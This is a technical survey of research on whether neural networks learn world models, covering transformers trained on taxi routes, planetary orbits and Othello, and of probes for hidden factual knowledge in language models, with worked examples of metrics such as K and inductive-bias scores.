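Researchers can also judge what a network has learned by training it a little further on a new task and seeing how it generalises. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with a transformer that predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly. When they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers did not follow Newton's law of gravity. They compare the transformer to Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses without explaining them, and ask whether it has also learned, as Newton did, how to get from the shape of an orbit to the force that causes it.

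### Route directions without a coherent map

The approach grew out of a study of taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan. Each sequence listed an origin and a destination, then moves such as "north" or "east". Almost every turn the transformers predicted was legal.

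Making legal moves can be weak evidence that a model has an internal map. The study gives the example of Connect Four on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows, where players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full. The program has no information about the board, but this becomes apparent only over long sequences of moves.

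The study therefore compared longer continuations, counting a continuation as accepted if the transformer gave every move in it a probability above 1 per cent. Compression precision measures how often the transformer accepts exactly the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. Distinction recall is calculated for two routes that lead to different situations. It measures how many of the continuations that are legal after only one of the routes are also accepted after only that one. The last column of the table shows how often the transformer still completed a valid route when random detours replaced 10 per cent of its moves.

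| Training routes | Legal next turn | Linear probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest paths with simulated traffic | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A probe could recover the taxi's location from the transformer's hidden states, but the next moves the transformer accepted often depended on the route the taxi had taken to get there. Even the map implied by the transformer trained on random walks had flyovers and streets running in impossible directions. Adding random errors to correct routes at the transformer's error rate produced a map much closer to the real one, so occasional errors do not explain the result.

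Short training may explain part of it. *Evaluating the World Model* used a single pass through the data, and *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that performance on this task generally has not converged after one pass. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) found that training a network to predict several moves at once improved compression precision.

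### The inductive bias probe

The taxi tests examine a finished network on the task it was trained for. The 2025 study looks instead at the network's inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow many. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns every input x to an underlying state φ(x).
2. Generate many small datasets in which the correct output depends only on the state.
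3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each dataset, which means continuing to train its weights.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and compare their predictions.

The simplest test case is a line of five positions. A sequence of moves (left, right or stay) starts at position 1, and the state is the position where it ends. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares this to a frog jumping along a row of lily pads. "Right" and "right, right, left" both end at position 2, while "right, right" ends at position 3. Each dataset gives every position a random label, 0 or 1. If the network generalises by position, each fine-tuned copy should give the first two sequences the same label.

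Two scores measure this, where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D and P is the share of cases across datasets and pairs of inputs:

R-IB = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) = φ(x′))

D-IB = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given φ(x) ≠ φ(x′))

R-IB measures how often the network gives the same label to sequences of moves that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures how often it gives different labels to sequences that lead to different states. Suppose that 75 of 100 copies give "right" and "right, right, left" the same label, and 50 give "right" and "right, right" the same label. On these pairs, R-IB is 0.75 and D-IB is 0.50. A network that tracks position perfectly should have a D-IB of 0.50, because two positions share a random label half the time. The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both measures are necessary, because a network that always gives the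 same label has a perfect R-IB, and one that guesses at random has a perfect D-IB.

A planet's state is not one of a few positions but a list of numbers: masses, relative position and relative velocity. For the orbits, the probe therefore measures how similar the copies' outputs are for two inputs:

Î(x, x′) = −(average over datasets of (m_D(x) − m_D(x′))²)

It then compares this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network generalises as the oracle does, plotting the two quantities against each other gives a diagonal line.

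### Orbits and forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each, and recorded the planets' positions at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, about 1.4 per cent of the Earth–Sun distance wide, and treated every bin as a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next token. On new solar systems, it explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from predicting that the planet would not move.

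For the inductive bias probe, the researchers fine-tuned copies of the model on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the state. The copies often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for very similar ones. A second transformer, trained only on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, did no better.

The next test concerned force itself. Newton's law gives the force between a star and a planet as

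F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the force vectors at 1 per cent of the points along the orbits of our own solar system's planets. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of the transformer's predictions gave five different formulas:

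| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the laws do not include distance. By contrast, a nearest-neighbour model that received the true states led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, but the search more likely returned five unrelated formulas because no short formula describes the predictions well. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, and the search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses.

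The nearest-neighbour model also had an advantage over the transformer, which could not infer a light planet's mass from the positions because that mass barely affects the orbit. The researchers reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data, but the transformer still had to work out the masses' effect from those two forces. This difficulty cannot explain the poor force vectors, because they were scaled so that the largest in each orbit had length 1, which cancels out the masses.

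### Othello boards and legal moves

The same study applied R-IB and D-IB to the line of positions and to Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. The networks learned to predict the next move from lists of moves alone. Besides transformers, the study tested four kinds of network that read a sequence step by step and update a running summary.

| Network | Legal moves in Othello | R-IB, five positions | D-IB, five positions | R-IB, Othello | D-IB, Othello |
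|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 99.2% | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 99.6% | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba | 99.9% | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 99.9% | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Transformer | 99.9% | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Transformer without earlier training | – | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

The networks were more likely to treat two different Othello boards alike when both allowed the same legal next moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for such pairs and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the networks often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. The networks seem to have retained the information about the board that their original task required, but lost some of the other information.

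The Othello results in the last row of the table are a problem for the probe. A transformer that had not been trained on any games before fine-tuning scored at least as well as one trained on 20 million, but the trained transformer was much better at learning new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it judged which colour had more discs with 95.6 per cent accuracy, compared with 75.4 per cent for the other.

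Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores also did better on three such tasks. They combined the two scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and published correlations with accuracy of 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, without their signs. Recalculating the correlations from the study's tables gives the same values, but negative, so networks with higher combined scores did worse. The correlations are also negative, about −0.6, among the five networks that had learned to predict moves. The Othello scores are therefore a poor guide to how well a network will learn new tasks about the board.

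The scores also depend on how much fine-tuning data each copy receives. As the number of examples increased from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

### What the states contain before fine-tuning

An ordinary probe tests what can already be decoded from a network, and its results can disagree with those of the inductive bias probe, which tests what the network readily learns next. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) probed a different Othello transformer without changing its weights. A linear probe identified squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty" with 99 per cent accuracy. When the labels were "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy was 75 per cent, below that of a baseline that used the positions where players had placed discs but ignored the flips.

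Vafa and colleagues criticize ordinary probes for this sensitivity to labels. Their own scores depend only on whether two inputs share a state, so renaming the colours does not change them. They also note that a probe cannot show which of several decodable descriptions the network uses. But the hidden states could still encode the board despite the disagreement. Many rules fit a hundred fine-tuning examples, and a network may learn one that does not involve the board even if the board is easy to decode.

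Fine-tuning can also destroy the representations it is meant to reveal. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment in *The Observer Effect in World Models* and compared several ways of predicting force in 50 unfamiliar test sets.

| Method | Correlation with true force | Mean percentage error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw inputs | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged transformer's hidden states | 0.91 | 25% |
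| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole transformer | 0.05 | 82% |

Full fine-tuning changed the deeper layers so much that their CKA with the original layers fell below 0.2. The planet's speed and its distance from the star became harder to read from the neurons that had changed most. Internò and colleagues attribute the damage partly to narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

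Fine-tuning can also make a network seem to have learned more than it had. On simulated supernovae, where the original networks predicted poorly, linear probes for energy reached a correlation of only about 0.2, but full fine-tuning reached 0.71. Success or failure after fine-tuning therefore does not prove whether the information was there beforehand.

The orbit replication also has gaps. Its baseline, a linear probe on the raw inputs, is easy to beat because force is not a linear function of position, and the comparison does not include an untrained transformer. Symbolic regression on the probe's predictions recovered a 1/r² term but added it to another term in distance and mass, whereas the law of gravity multiplies 1/r² by the two masses. The researchers also did not alter the decoded force inside the transformer to see whether its orbit predictions changed.

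Vafa and colleagues want to include fine-tuning in their test because people adapt large pretrained models to new tasks. Information that disappears during fine-tuning is of little use for that purpose. Their experiment cannot settle the separate question of whether training on orbits produced a representation of force.

### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

The orbit transformer's training may also have made the law of gravity harder to find. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) examined the version that Vafa and colleagues had released. Neighbouring position bins started out as unrelated tokens, so the transformer had to learn which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly: the best linear readout explained 86 per cent of the variation in each coordinate. Inaccurate positions make it hard to compute distances, and therefore the forces that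 depend on them.

Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on continuous coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training to keep small errors from building up when the network predicted many steps ahead. They then varied how many past positions the network received, and used linear probes to look for force and for the parameters of the orbit's ellipse.

| Past positions visible | Force: variation explained | Ellipse: variation explained |
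|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

Two positions are enough to predict the next one if the network can work out the acceleration. For a short time step Δt, the position p satisfies

p(t + Δt) ≈ 2p(t) − p(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. This worked better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise in any one of them. The more accurate network was thus the one with the less precise encoding of force.

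Vafa and colleagues left out the pull between planets, so every simulated orbit was an ellipse. Kepler's laws were enough to predict these orbits, so the transformer could have improved its predictions without learning Newton's law or representing force. A stronger test would use planets that visibly disturb each other's orbits, because a fixed ellipse would no longer fit.

The high score for force with two positions could arise even if the network never computes force as a separate quantity. Rearranging the equation gives the acceleration as a weighted sum of three positions, so a linear probe can approximately recover the acceleration from any hidden state that contains the last two positions and the predicted next one. Liu and colleagues also used the same star mass throughout, so they did not test whether the network learns how force depends on mass.

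Other architectures can lead to the full law. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) describes a graph neural network that computes interactions between pairs of bodies and was trained on 30 years of solar-system data. Symbolic regression on the learned interactions produced Newton's law of gravity. But as Vafa and colleagues note, the network had Newton's laws of motion built in, so it only had to find the formula for the force.

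Evidence that does not rely on fine-tuning comes from agents that learn to control simulated objects, such as a pole balanced on a cart. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, studied agents that predict how their own hidden state will change after each action. Their measure, latent rollout consistency, is

LRC(H) = R²(z_H, ẑ_H)

where z_H is the hidden state that the agent computes from what actually happens over H steps, and ẑ_H is the one it predicted from the starting point and the actions alone. R² is the share of variation that the prediction explains. Some agents that learned from camera images earned high rewards with an LRC near zero.

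Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then took TD-MPC2 agents, removed the parts that had learned to estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned using only the agents' predictions of hidden states. Versions with a high LRC did as well as before. On the pole-and-cart task and a pendulum task, the image-based versions did much worse, so their earlier success had depended on the removed parts rather than on an accurate model of the motion.

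## Facts that a language model ranks correctly but does not say

It is easier to check whether a network has learned a single fact, such as who wrote a book, than a physical law, partly because a law can take many forms inside the network. If a language model names the wrong author, researchers can test whether a probe on its hidden states still ranks the right one above other names. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such hidden knowledge and reports that a probe on hidden states ranked candidate answers more accurately than any of three scores based on the model's outputs.

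### Choosing among thirty sampled answers

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had suggested as much in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*. They trained linear probes to predict whether an answer that a model had just written was correct. The probes did best on the hidden state at the answer itself, such as at "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, they reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral 7B and 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, while the best scores computed from the models' outputs reached 0.75 and 0.79.

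Orgad and colleagues then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to pick one. Accuracy rose on all three tasks they tried. The gain was 30 to 40 percentage points for some groups of questions that the model did not tend to answer correctly. However, a probe trained on one task and tested on another rarely did better than the output scores alone, so the probes did not detect a general signal of truth.

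An AUC that pools answers to many questions can also be high when the score does not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of its sampled answers right on easy questions and 10 per cent right on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A score of 1 for every answer to an easy question and 0 for every answer to a hard one has an AUC of 0.90.

### K, K* and hidden knowledge

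Gekhman and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing answers only within a question. Let a be a correct answer to question q, ã a plausible incorrect one, and S(q, a) the score that some method gives to a. Then

K = (number of pairs with S(q, a) > S(q, ã)) / (number of correct–incorrect pairs)

The full definition averages this share over different phrasings of the question, but the experiment used only one phrasing. A random ordering gives a K of about 0.5. The easy-or-hard score above gives a K of 0, because ties do not count.

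K* is 1 if K is 1, and 0 otherwise. It is therefore 1 only for questions on which every correct answer, including variants such as "NYC" and "New York City", scores higher than every incorrect one. A single mislabelled answer can change K* from 1 to 0, so K is the main measure.

A score is external if it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to tokens. An internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

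average K of one internal score > highest average K of any external score + Δ

where Δ is a margin that excludes chance differences. One internal score is enough, because it shows that the hidden states contain the ranking. But every external score must fall short, since a single good one would show that the ranking is already available from the outputs.

The experiment used three external scores:

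- **Likelihood** is the probability that the model would write the answer, which is the product of its token probabilities.
- **Length-adjusted likelihood** is the nth root of that product for an answer of n tokens, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.
- **P(True)** is the probability that the model chooses "correct" when a prompt shows it the question with a proposed answer and asks for a verdict.

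### The Volvo B58

One test question was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate answer | Likelihood | Length-adjusted likelihood | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
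| BMW | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| K | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 1 |

Two correct and four incorrect answers make eight pairs. Likelihood ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", and "Volvo Buses" above none. Adjusting for length moves "BMW Group" just above "Volvo", so one fewer pair is ranked correctly. P(True) ranks "Volvo Buses" above three wrong answers and "Volvo" above two. It also ties "Volvo Buses" with "BMW Group". Counting that tie as half a success, as AUC usually does, would raise the result from 0.625 to 0.69.

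Only the probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so K* is 1 for the probe and 0 for the other scores. But the probe's scores are all below 0.5, so as a yes/no classifier with the usual cut-off, it would reject both correct answers. K measures only the order. A random ordering of these six answers would put the two correct ones on top one time in 15.

K also depends on which candidates are on the list. If the list had contained only "Volvo" and "BMW engines", K would have been 1 for all four scores. Gekhman and colleagues therefore drew the wrong answers from the model's own samples, which tend to include the mistakes it is most likely to make.

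### Three models and 1,700 questions

The questions came from EntityQuestions, a collection based on the Wikidata database. They asked who a person is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and leave little room for dispute.

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. Each model gave one answer to each question by greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next token, and 1,000 more by random sampling. For 64 per cent of questions, the database's answer was not among them, so the researchers added it. Another language model labelled the answers as correct or incorrect. In a human check, its labels were more than 99 per cent accurate, although most of the answers were plainly wrong and therefore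 easy to judge.

The internal score was the output of a linear probe on the hidden state for a question and a candidate answer. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions that the model answered correctly by greedy decoding. Each question supplied two examples, the correct answer and an incorrect one that the model had produced at a high sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common.

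Gekhman and colleagues deliberately used questions that the model could already answer. In an ordinary sample, most correct answers come from questions the model can answer and most incorrect ones from questions it can't, so a probe could learn to recognise familiar questions without learning to compare answers. The researchers did not check whether this would have happened in their experiment.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external scores for every model and relation, and every difference was statistically significant. On average, its K was 40 per cent higher, in relative terms, than that of the best external score. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama. P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it performed well enough in Llama to explain the small gap there. A large gap can therefore result from a weak external score as well as from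 a strong internal one.

The practical gain from the probe was smaller. The next table shows accuracy when each method chose one answer from the samples.

| How the answer was chosen | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1% | 18.8% | 22.7% |
| Highest likelihood | 23.6% | 20.0% | 23.2% |
| Highest probe score | 25.4% | 22.0% | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the database's answer added | 34.5% | 33.9% | 27.6% |
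| Perfect choice among the samples | 44.2% | 38.9% | 49.8% |

Gemma had the largest gap in K but gained only one percentage point over greedy decoding. K gives equal weight to every pair, so it can rise substantially without the right answer ranking first. The comparison also leaves out P(True), so it does not show how much of the gain required access to hidden states.

### Answers that 1,000 samples never produced

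In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the database's answer above every incorrect candidate although the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. Under stricter conditions, Gekhman and colleagues counted such cases in 7.2 per cent of questions. These conditions required that no correct answer in any wording appear among the samples, that the likelihood of the database's answer be below 1 per cent, and that K* for the probe be 1.

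These cases show that sampling can miss answers that the probe would choose, but not that the model is unable to produce them. An answer with a probability of one in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 samples. Some of the top rankings could also be luck. A random ordering of one right answer and nine different wrong ones puts the right one first a tenth of the time, so the 7.2 per cent would be easier to interpret next to the rate expected by chance.

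None of the three conditions requires P(True) to fail. If P(True) also ranks the added answer first, the model can recognise the answer when a prompt proposes it, so the fact is not hidden under the paper's definition. That failure to generate the answer would be interesting but less surprising, since people also often recognise names they could not recall.

The prompt also matters. It told the models to reply with only the correct entity, and Gekhman and colleagues say a more carefully written prompt might have done much better. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) used the same four relations to test three models that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning first. With reasoning, the models found correct answers that they had missed in up to 100 samples without it. Meaningless text produced part of the gain. When the researchers replaced the reasoning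 of Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think" repeated to the same length, its accuracy on these questions was 55.4 per cent, compared with 45.7 per cent without reasoning. Recalling related facts helped further. These were different models, so the result doesn't show what Llama, Mistral or Gemma would have done, but it suggests that a model may fail to give an answer under one prompt that it can give under another.

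### External scores that nobody tried

The definition of hidden knowledge requires the internal score to beat every external score, and Gekhman and colleagues tested three. They also asked the models to rate answers in words or numbers, but dropped this method after poor early results. The probe beat three reasonable external scores, which is good evidence for hidden knowledge but cannot establish that it would beat every external score.

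K, like AUC, depends only on the order of the scores, so a misplaced cut-off cannot explain the gap. Averaging P(True) over several prompts, showing the model solved examples first, or letting it reason before judging could still close some of the gap. In a different task, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that most of the apparent gap was already present in the output scores (*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*).

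*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with *Inside-Out*, suggests that the right context might bring out knowledge that seems accessible only through hidden states. It counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it after reading the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known if the model can also answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of 2,150 facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without reasoning. Reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that models encoded but did not know directly.

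A further difficulty lies in the word "every". A model computes its output scores z from its last hidden state h, after rescaling, as z = Uh, where U has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of values in h. If the columns of U are linearly independent, then

h = (UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀz

and anything that a linear probe can read from h can also be computed from the full list of output scores. The probabilities determine those scores up to a constant added to all of them, so at most one direction in h is lost. Taken literally, the definition would therefore count almost any probe on the last layer as an external score. Hidden knowledge would then have to come from information in earlier layers that the last one has lost. The alternative is to limit external scores to simple ones such as P(True), and then the size of the gap depends on where the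 researcher draws the line.

A trained readout can find far more in a model's output scores than its answer reveals, even when it uses only a small part of them. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images and text whether a picture contained a certain object, then trained linear probes on the highest output scores for the one-word reply. From the scores for "yes" and "no" alone, the probes recovered mainly properties that affect the answer, such as noise in the picture. With more of the top scores, they could also recover properties that the question had not mentioned, such as the object's material. The study did not involve facts learned in training.

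### What the labels contribute

The probe was trained on 2,000 pairs of labelled answers, while the likelihood scores and P(True) used no labels. The internal score therefore had both access to hidden states and training on the task. A fairer test would give the same labels to an external method, for instance by training a small classifier on several output scores.

The probe probably did not learn the facts from its training labels. Gekhman and colleagues removed training questions that also appeared in the test set, and a linear probe cannot learn who wrote one novel from examples of who wrote other novels. Halving the training data also made little difference to the probe's performance.

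But the probe could have learned what correct answers tend to look like. Its correct examples exactly matched the database's wording and were the model's most likely answers, whereas its incorrect examples came from high-temperature sampling and may often have been odd or badly formed. A preference for clean, complete names would help on the test, which compares the database's answer with the model's samples. In the Volvo example, "BMW engines" is not the name of a company. The same company or record label can also be the right answer to both training and test questions, so the probe could learn that some names are right more often than others.

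The likelihood scores control for part of this, because a probe that had learned only which answers are likely under the model would do no better than those scores. They do not control for wording or for how common an answer is. Training the same kind of probe on the candidate answers without their questions would show how much of K comes from these cues. Using only wrong answers in the form of database entries, such as the names of people who wrote similar books, would also show this.

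### Probes on another model's hidden states

If a probe can predict a model's mistakes from its hidden states, it may be using information that only this model has, or it may just be recognising hard questions. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) distinguished between these explanations by training probes on one model's hidden states for the question alone to predict whether another model would answer correctly. They used Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and a model that turns text into vectors for tasks such as search, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems.

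On the full test sets, a model's own hidden states gave no consistent advantage in predicting its own success. Gemma's hidden states gave an advantage of about 0.02 AUC on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' success. This suggests that Gemma's representations are better in general, rather than that they contain special information about its own answers.

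The models were right or wrong together on about 80 per cent of the factual questions, so signs that one would succeed also predicted success for another. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on questions where exactly one of the two models was right, without retraining the probes. On factual questions, a model's own states now predicted its correctness better than the other model's states did in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC. This advantage was absent in early layers and grew with depth. There was no advantage on mathematics problems. When they added the larger Qwen 3 32B, the advantage held on two of the factual datasets but became less consistent on the third.

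The disagreement test handicaps the other model's probe. If that probe relies on signs that its own model will succeed, those signs are misleading on the questions in this test. The result is therefore better evidence that model-specific information exists than of how much that information would help on ordinary questions.

This finding is a serious correction to claims that a model's hidden states reveal its own errors, since most of what such probes detect before an answer can apparently be detected from other models' states too. It has less force against *Inside-Out*, where the probe also reads a candidate answer and ranks it against other answers to the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the ranking. Hidden knowledge also doesn't have to be unique to one model. If Llama's states also rank "Volvo Buses" first, both models may encode the fact. Running the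 *Inside-Out* test with another model's states would still be useful for facts that the other model is known to lack. If its states ranked the answers just as well, the probe would have to be using general cues about plausible answers.

### Recall and truth

A probe that ranks an answer highly may also be detecting that the model has learned some connection between the answer and the subject, whether or not it is the right one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama and Chicago, which often occur together in training text. This link can help a model answer some questions about Obama correctly, but it can also lead the model to say that he was born in Chicago instead of Honolulu. They argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

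To test this, they asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about Wikidata facts. They divided the wrong answers into two groups by blocking the model's attention to the subject's name and measuring how much its output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as an associated hallucination, meaning one that depends on something the model has learned about the subject. They classed the rest as unassociated hallucinations. They then trained detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers.

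| Basis for detection | Associated errors, AUC (Llama / Mistral) | Unassociated errors, AUC (Llama / Mistral) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 / 0.63 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the subject's name | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.91 / 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject's name | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.92 / 0.87 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 / 0.46 | 0.86 / 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.84 |

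A subject's popularity, measured by visits to its Wikipedia page, detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. Much of the apparent truth signal could therefore just reflect whether the subject appeared in the model's training data. Associated errors made up only 16 per cent of Llama's mistakes overall, but about 29 per cent for the most popular subjects, so a detector that works well on average can do much worse on those subjects.

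The same difference appeared when Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline to answer. After training on unassociated errors, it declined 82 per cent of new questions of that kind, but the figure was only 33 per cent when it was trained and tested on associated errors.

Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the blocking test selects errors that depend on the subject as strongly as correct answers do. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for attention, but they found the same pattern when they altered the hidden states directly. The word "mainly" in their conclusion matters because the last hidden state contains some information about which recalled answers are correct. Its AUC of 0.69 is too low for a reliable detector, but well above the 0.49 from answer probability.

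Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, only partly confirmed earlier findings about truth in hidden states, and found that probes still had trouble with answers that the models had generated themselves. *Cognitive Dissonance* (2023) attributes disagreements between probes and outputs mostly to different routes to a prediction, and only rarely to anything like deception.

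The recall finding does not overturn the *Inside-Out* result. Cheang and colleagues judged one answer per question, whereas K compares several answers about the same subject, so familiarity with the subject cannot help to rank them. But the strength of each answer's association with the subject could still affect the ranking. "Volvo Buses" may rank first because it has the strongest association with "Volvo B58" rather than because the hidden state represents who made the bus. A stricter version of K would use wrong answers that are strongly associated with the subject through another relation, such as a book's translator when the question asks for its author. If the probe still ranked the right answer first, association alone would no longer explain its success.

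## Grammar and geometry tasks on which probes outscore the model's own answers

Two 2026 studies compared probes with models' own answers on tasks where the prompt contains everything the answer depends on, so the model does not have to recall a fact from training, such as who made a bus. Lu and colleagues asked language models who would leave in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave". Liang and colleagues asked models how the shapes in a technical drawing relate to one another. Probes outscored the models' answers in both studies, by up to 0.65 in the first and 0.69 in the second, on scales from 0 to 1.

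### Who leaves when John promises Mary to leave

In "John told Mary to leave", the one to leave is Mary, the object of "told". Linguists call this object control. In "John promised Mary to leave", the one to leave is John, the subject of "promised", which is called subject control. Choosing the nearest noun before "leave" gives the right answer with "told" but the wrong one with "promised".

Earlier work had already found that probes and answers can disagree about grammar. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and found that a probe's accuracy did not predict how well the model told grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Lu and colleagues compare the two on the same items. They wrote 48 sentences, 16 each in English, Chinese and German, half with subject control and half with object control. For each sentence, they measured whether the right noun beat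 the wrong one at three levels:

- **The model's answer.** The model reads the sentence with a question about who is to leave, or with two paraphrases to choose from. Its answer is the option to which it gives the higher probability.
- **The output map applied to inner layers.** The study takes W_U, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into token scores, and applies it to the hidden state h_ℓ at every layer ℓ. It compares the scores of the two nouns in W_U h_ℓ and reports the best layer.
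- **The best probe.** A linear probe reads the hidden states at the first noun, the second noun and the verb, in five different combinations. It trains on 47 sentences and classifies the remaining one, 48 times over. The study reports the highest accuracy for any layer and combination.

Two scores then compare the probe with the answers:

recoverability surplus = best probe accuracy − mean answer accuracy

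behaviour-to-recoverability ratio = mean answer accuracy / best probe accuracy

Qwen3-0.6B Instruct, a small model trained to follow instructions, scored 0.417 in the question format and 0.604 in the paraphrase format, for a mean of 0.510. Its best probe scored 0.833, so the surplus is 0.833 − 0.510 = 0.323 and the ratio is 0.510 / 0.833 = 0.612.

| Model | Probe (best) | Output map (best layer) | Answers (mean) | Surplus | Ratio |
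|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B Base | 0.938 | 0.708 | 0.594 | 0.344 | 0.633 |
| Qwen3-0.6B Instruct | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.612 |
| Qwen3-14B Instruct | 1.000 | 0.792 | 0.792 | 0.208 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Base | 0.812 | 0.688 | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.705 |
| Llama-3.2-1B Instruct | 0.625 | 0.583 | 0.510 | 0.115 | 0.817 |
| Gemma-4 E4B | 0.604 | 0.604 | 0.562 | 0.042 | 0.931 |
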